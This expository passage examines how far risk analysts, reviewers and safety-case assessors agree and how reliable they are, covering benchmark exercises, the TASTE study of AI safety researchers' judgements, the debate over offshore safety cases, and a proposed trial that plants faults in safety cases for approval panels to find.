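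### Several teams, one plant

In the European ASSURANCE project, which ended in the early 2000s, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the exercise. For some accidents, the teams' frequency estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Their estimates of the consequences also differed widely.

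To find out why, the coordinators broke the calculations into small steps and compared the teams' answers at each one. The differences came from the assumptions, failure data and calculation methods each team chose. The teams that estimated probabilities still agreed well on which accidents deserved the most attention. But ranking accidents by their consequences alone could give a completely different order, so the agreement depended on using the same general approach.

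Differences this large matter when a regulator compares one team's figure with a fixed limit. If one team puts the yearly risk to a member of the public at 1 in 3 million and another at 1 in 30,000, Britain's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million lies between them. The duty-holder would have little more to do if it had hired the first team, but would have to look for further safety measures if it had hired the second. A regulator can rely more on a team's ranking of the hazards than on its risk figure, at least among teams that use the same approach.

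Human reliability analysts estimate how likely operators are to make a particular mistake. The International HRA Empirical Study tested their predictions against real behaviour, which few benchmark exercises can do. At the Halden research centre in Norway, 14 crews of nuclear plant operators dealt with simulated emergencies, including a burst tube in a steam generator. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how the crews would perform. One crew was too slow to isolate the leak in the standard version of the burst-tube emergency, compared with seven in a harder version where other failures hid the usual signs.

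The analysts' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. This was partly because they used different methods, so a later American study gave each method to two or three teams. Teams using the same method still disagreed. They had studied the operators' task in different depth, formed different views of what would make it hard, and had to decide for themselves how to turn those views into numbers. Requiring everyone to use one method would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

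Fourteen crews are enough to show that a task is hard, but too few to check an estimate of one failure in 1,000 attempts. The studies are therefore most informative about difficult tasks, where failures are frequent enough to count.

### Reviewers and planted errors

These exercises tested people who produce risk analyses. Published experiments on people who review safety arguments are few and small. The two reviewers who marked fallacies for Greenwell and colleagues had few findings in common, but nobody knew how many fallacies the arguments contained, so the study could not show how many each reviewer missed. Researchers can count the misses if they plant the errors themselves.

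In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, by sending them papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors in the first paper. Training made little difference to how many they found later.

If each reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of spotting an error and they work independently, three reviewers would catch about 64 per cent of errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would probably be lower, because some errors are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. The *BMJ* figures do not apply directly to safety assessors, who usually have far more time than journal reviewers and can ask the developer questions. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that experienced reviewers notice most of the errors in a document.

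### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measured how far AI safety researchers agree when they score research proposals, a task with no correct answers to look up. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience gave scores from 1 to 5 to 135 proposals, all written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

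The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, whom the researcher had not spoken to about that proposal. Random choices would agree about 50 per cent of the time. The results for proposals on the same question depended on how confident researchers said they were.

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
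| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion did not bring the two pairs closer together overall. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the strong-confidence judgements in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77 per cent of the time. That figure covers only the clearest cases, so it does not measure how often experts agree in general.

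An analysis of the recorded discussions, which used an AI model to sort them, suggests which disagreements written guidance could prevent. In 37 per cent of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, a researcher did not know about earlier work, or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question. Better drafting and briefing would remove many of these. Another 21 per cent came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion, which an organisation could settle by fixing the weights. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work on future AI systems. A rule can make everyone assume the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

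The best-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the recorded choices 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing. Someone tossing a coin for all 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent on 95 per cent of attempts, so Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, so they provide less information than 92 pairs with no proposals in common would. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun of the benchmark in which two other newer models scored near chance.

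Some of the models' errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Reversing the order of the same two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. An agency that wants AI help with reviewing safety cases could run the same test by reordering the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

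These percentages all measure agreement with the researchers' recorded opinions, not correctness. Baig and colleagues did not compare those opinions with what happened when somebody carried out the research. A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks wherever its choices differed from theirs. A model trained to score 100 per cent would have learned their preferences, including any mistakes they share.

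A commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The study's timetable supports this, since they had 90 minutes to work alone and 60 minutes for discussion for every 15 proposals. Safety case assessors with several weeks might agree more often. Their task is also different, because they judge whether a claim is true rather than whether a research proposal is worth trying.

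### The missing evidence on safety

Even if assessors agree perfectly, their process might do nothing for safety. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three work at the University of York, where researchers helped to develop the modern method in the 1990s, so they had no obvious reason to play down its record.

The main study that Habli and colleagues found of whether safety cases work, by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. It collected seven claims, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to test. Other reports describe large projects that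 used safety cases and went well, but the projects differ too much for anyone to tell what the safety case contributed. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2012) examined 217 studies of safety evidence in *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety* and also called for more empirical research in industry.

Few other safety activities have better evidence behind them than safety cases do, so the gap in evidence is no argument for replacing safety cases with prescriptive rules, whose supporters would face the same demand for proof. Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether a safety case does more good than the same money and effort spent on something else. A safety case almost certainly has some effect, because it takes engineers' time away from other safety work, and the system is worse off if that is the only effect.

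They also want researchers to spell out how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, so that each step can be tested separately. For example, engineers writing the argument might find a contradiction and tell the designers, who then change the system. A study might find that this happens only when the designers respect the engineers who wrote the argument. That finding would be useful long before there were enough accidents to count, because an organisation could give the work to more senior engineers.

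### The dispute over offshore accidents

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. In a 2011 paper she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and she discussed the Nimrod at length as an example. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". The paper appeared soon after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when Americans were debating whether to adopt safety cases offshore, and it attracted much attention.

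Wilkinson replied to her in a paper with the same title as hers, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He objects that she gave no source for the claim and that published North Sea data do not support it. He is right that a claim this serious needed a source. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show whether accidents became less common when the rules changed.

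A higher accident rate offshore would not have proved Leveson's point, because oil platforms may be more dangerous than other workplaces under any rules. They hold large amounts of flammable gas, and people live beside it. Britain introduced safety cases offshore because an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 had killed 167 men. If governments impose safety cases on their most dangerous industries, those industries will have high accident rates even if the safety cases work.

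The same difficulty affects Leveson's favourable example, the US Navy's submarine certification programme, which relies on strict, detailed requirements. Wilkinson points out that one organisation runs a small number of similar submarine classes, while many companies run offshore installations that differ in design and equipment, so detailed rules may suit submarines but fail on offshore installations.

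The two are closer on confirmation bias. Wilkinson accepts that it is a danger, but replies that British and Australian regulators exist partly to challenge what operators write. This is a reasonable answer where the regulator is competent, but it means that the benefit of a safety case depends on the assessors as well as the document. He also accepts that rigorous studies are scarce. He helped to develop Britain's offshore regime and design Australia's offshore regulator, so he is not a neutral judge.

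He complains that Leveson should have quoted more from a 2003 review that the consultancy Vectra Group wrote for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The review found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards, and mixed views about their effect on safety culture. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered *perceived* benefits and disadvantages, as its title states, so it mostly shows what people in the industry believed.

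An earlier paper, *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), gives more concrete evidence. While preparing its safety case, one operator realised that long stretches of pressure relief piping had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on changes. Another decided to move its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, a length it calculated from the possible effects of a pipe failure on the main platform. An engineer can explain how these changes would save lives in a fire, but the examples do not show what the operators would have done under a different regime, and a favourable account tends to select successes.

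Wilkinson also reports that some well-run installations submitted poor safety cases, while some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were. A regulator that graded only the documents would have misjudged both. A study of whether safety cases work therefore has to measure the state of an installation separately from the quality of its safety case.

### Rare accidents and simultaneous reforms

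Wilkinson regards fewer major incidents as the ultimate test, and thought in 2002 that historians would have to judge the result. Major incidents are so rare that this test takes a long time. Suppose an offshore region has had one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new regime halves the rate. After 20 years, the chance of having seen no disaster is 61 per cent if the regime works and 37 per cent if it makes no difference, so a disaster-free record is only about 1.7 times as likely under the better regime. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 400 years of records, even if they knew the old rate exactly.

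Pooling data from several countries would shorten the wait but mix different industries. Researchers could count minor injuries, which are common, but Wilkinson warns that injury rates do not track the risk of a major accident. For example, a company can prevent most falls on the stairs and still let its gas pipes corrode.

Governments also tend to change several things at once after a disaster. After Piper Alpha, Britain gave responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and then introduced safety cases. Any of these changes, or the shock of the disaster itself, could explain any later fall in accidents. Some improvement is likely even without reform, because an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one. Better reporting can also make a successful reform look like a failure, because companies begin to record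 small leaks that they used to ignore.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would address some of these problems. It would compare three ways of justifying an aircraft's software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to an accident. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

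The sketch also allows for the benefit to vary by system. A more rigorous argument might add little for familiar wheel-braking software, but much more for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to justify the same system several times, or that industry would fund such studies. They expect researchers to learn more, in practice, from observing individual projects in detail. Observation can show how engineers use a safety case, but it gives no estimate of how many dangerous faults a review misses.

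### A trial of an approval process

An agency could measure how reliable its own process is at lower cost by repeating only the review, since several panels can assess the same safety case without anyone building the system again.

1. **Prepare the cases.** The organisers take a dozen safety cases from finished projects and remove the names. They make a second version of each with planted faults, such as a missing hazard, a test run under the wrong conditions, or two supposedly independent arguments that rest on the same data. Some faults should come from real accidents, so that the trial doesn't contain only those that are easy to invent. A separate group of specialists confirms that each fault ought to change the decision.

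2. **Assign the panels by lot.** Some panels work from a checklist, others use their own judgement, and others do both. No panel sees two versions of the same case or talks to another panel. Members know that somebody may have altered a case, but not which one. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

3. **Record verdicts and reasons separately.** A panel may refuse a faulty case because of something harmless. It may also accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as METR did with Anthropic. The organisers count the faults each panel found, the sound cases it refused and the hours it spent. Without the unaltered versions, a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score.

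4. **Collect predictions.** Before a real system starts operating, each assessor privately gives probabilities for lesser incidents in its first year, such as a shutdown valve failing a routine test or staff bypassing an alarm. The organisers keep the predictions sealed and later score them for calibration.

Suppose panels with only a checklist catch 40 per cent of planted faults and those that also use judgement catch 60 per cent. To have a four in five chance of detecting that difference, the trial needs about 100 opportunities to catch a fault in each group, or roughly 12 panels per group if each reviews a case with eight faults. It would probably need more, because a panel that misses one fault is likely to miss others like it. Eight faults in one case might also make the panel suspicious, and spreading them over several cases would take more of its time.

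The panels will find real faults as well as planted ones, and the overlap between two panels can be used to estimate how many real faults remain undetected. If one panel finds 12 real faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the panels have found 16 different faults, so about four remain undetected. This method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, as seems likely, the true number is higher.

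Assessors can get feedback by predicting lesser incidents, because catastrophes are too rare to provide it. Suppose an assessor gives each of 30 incidents a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year, and seven or more happen. If the incidents are independent, the probability of that result is about 3 per cent when the assessor is right and about 84 per cent when the true chance of each incident is 30 per cent. One year of predictions can therefore show that an assessor is overoptimistic. The test's organisers have to choose incidents that could lead to a major accident, such as gas leaks, because an assessor who predicts minor injuries well may know little about explosions.

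A trial of this kind would measure how well a process finds faults, not whether it prevents accidents. A regulator introducing safety cases in stages could collect some evidence on accident prevention by choosing at random which sites go first. For a few years it could compare leaks and safety equipment failures at sites with and without the new requirement, all under the same regulator and the same other reforms. Inspectors who don't know which group a site belongs to would have to count the leaks and failures, because preparing a safety case may lead a company to report more of them.
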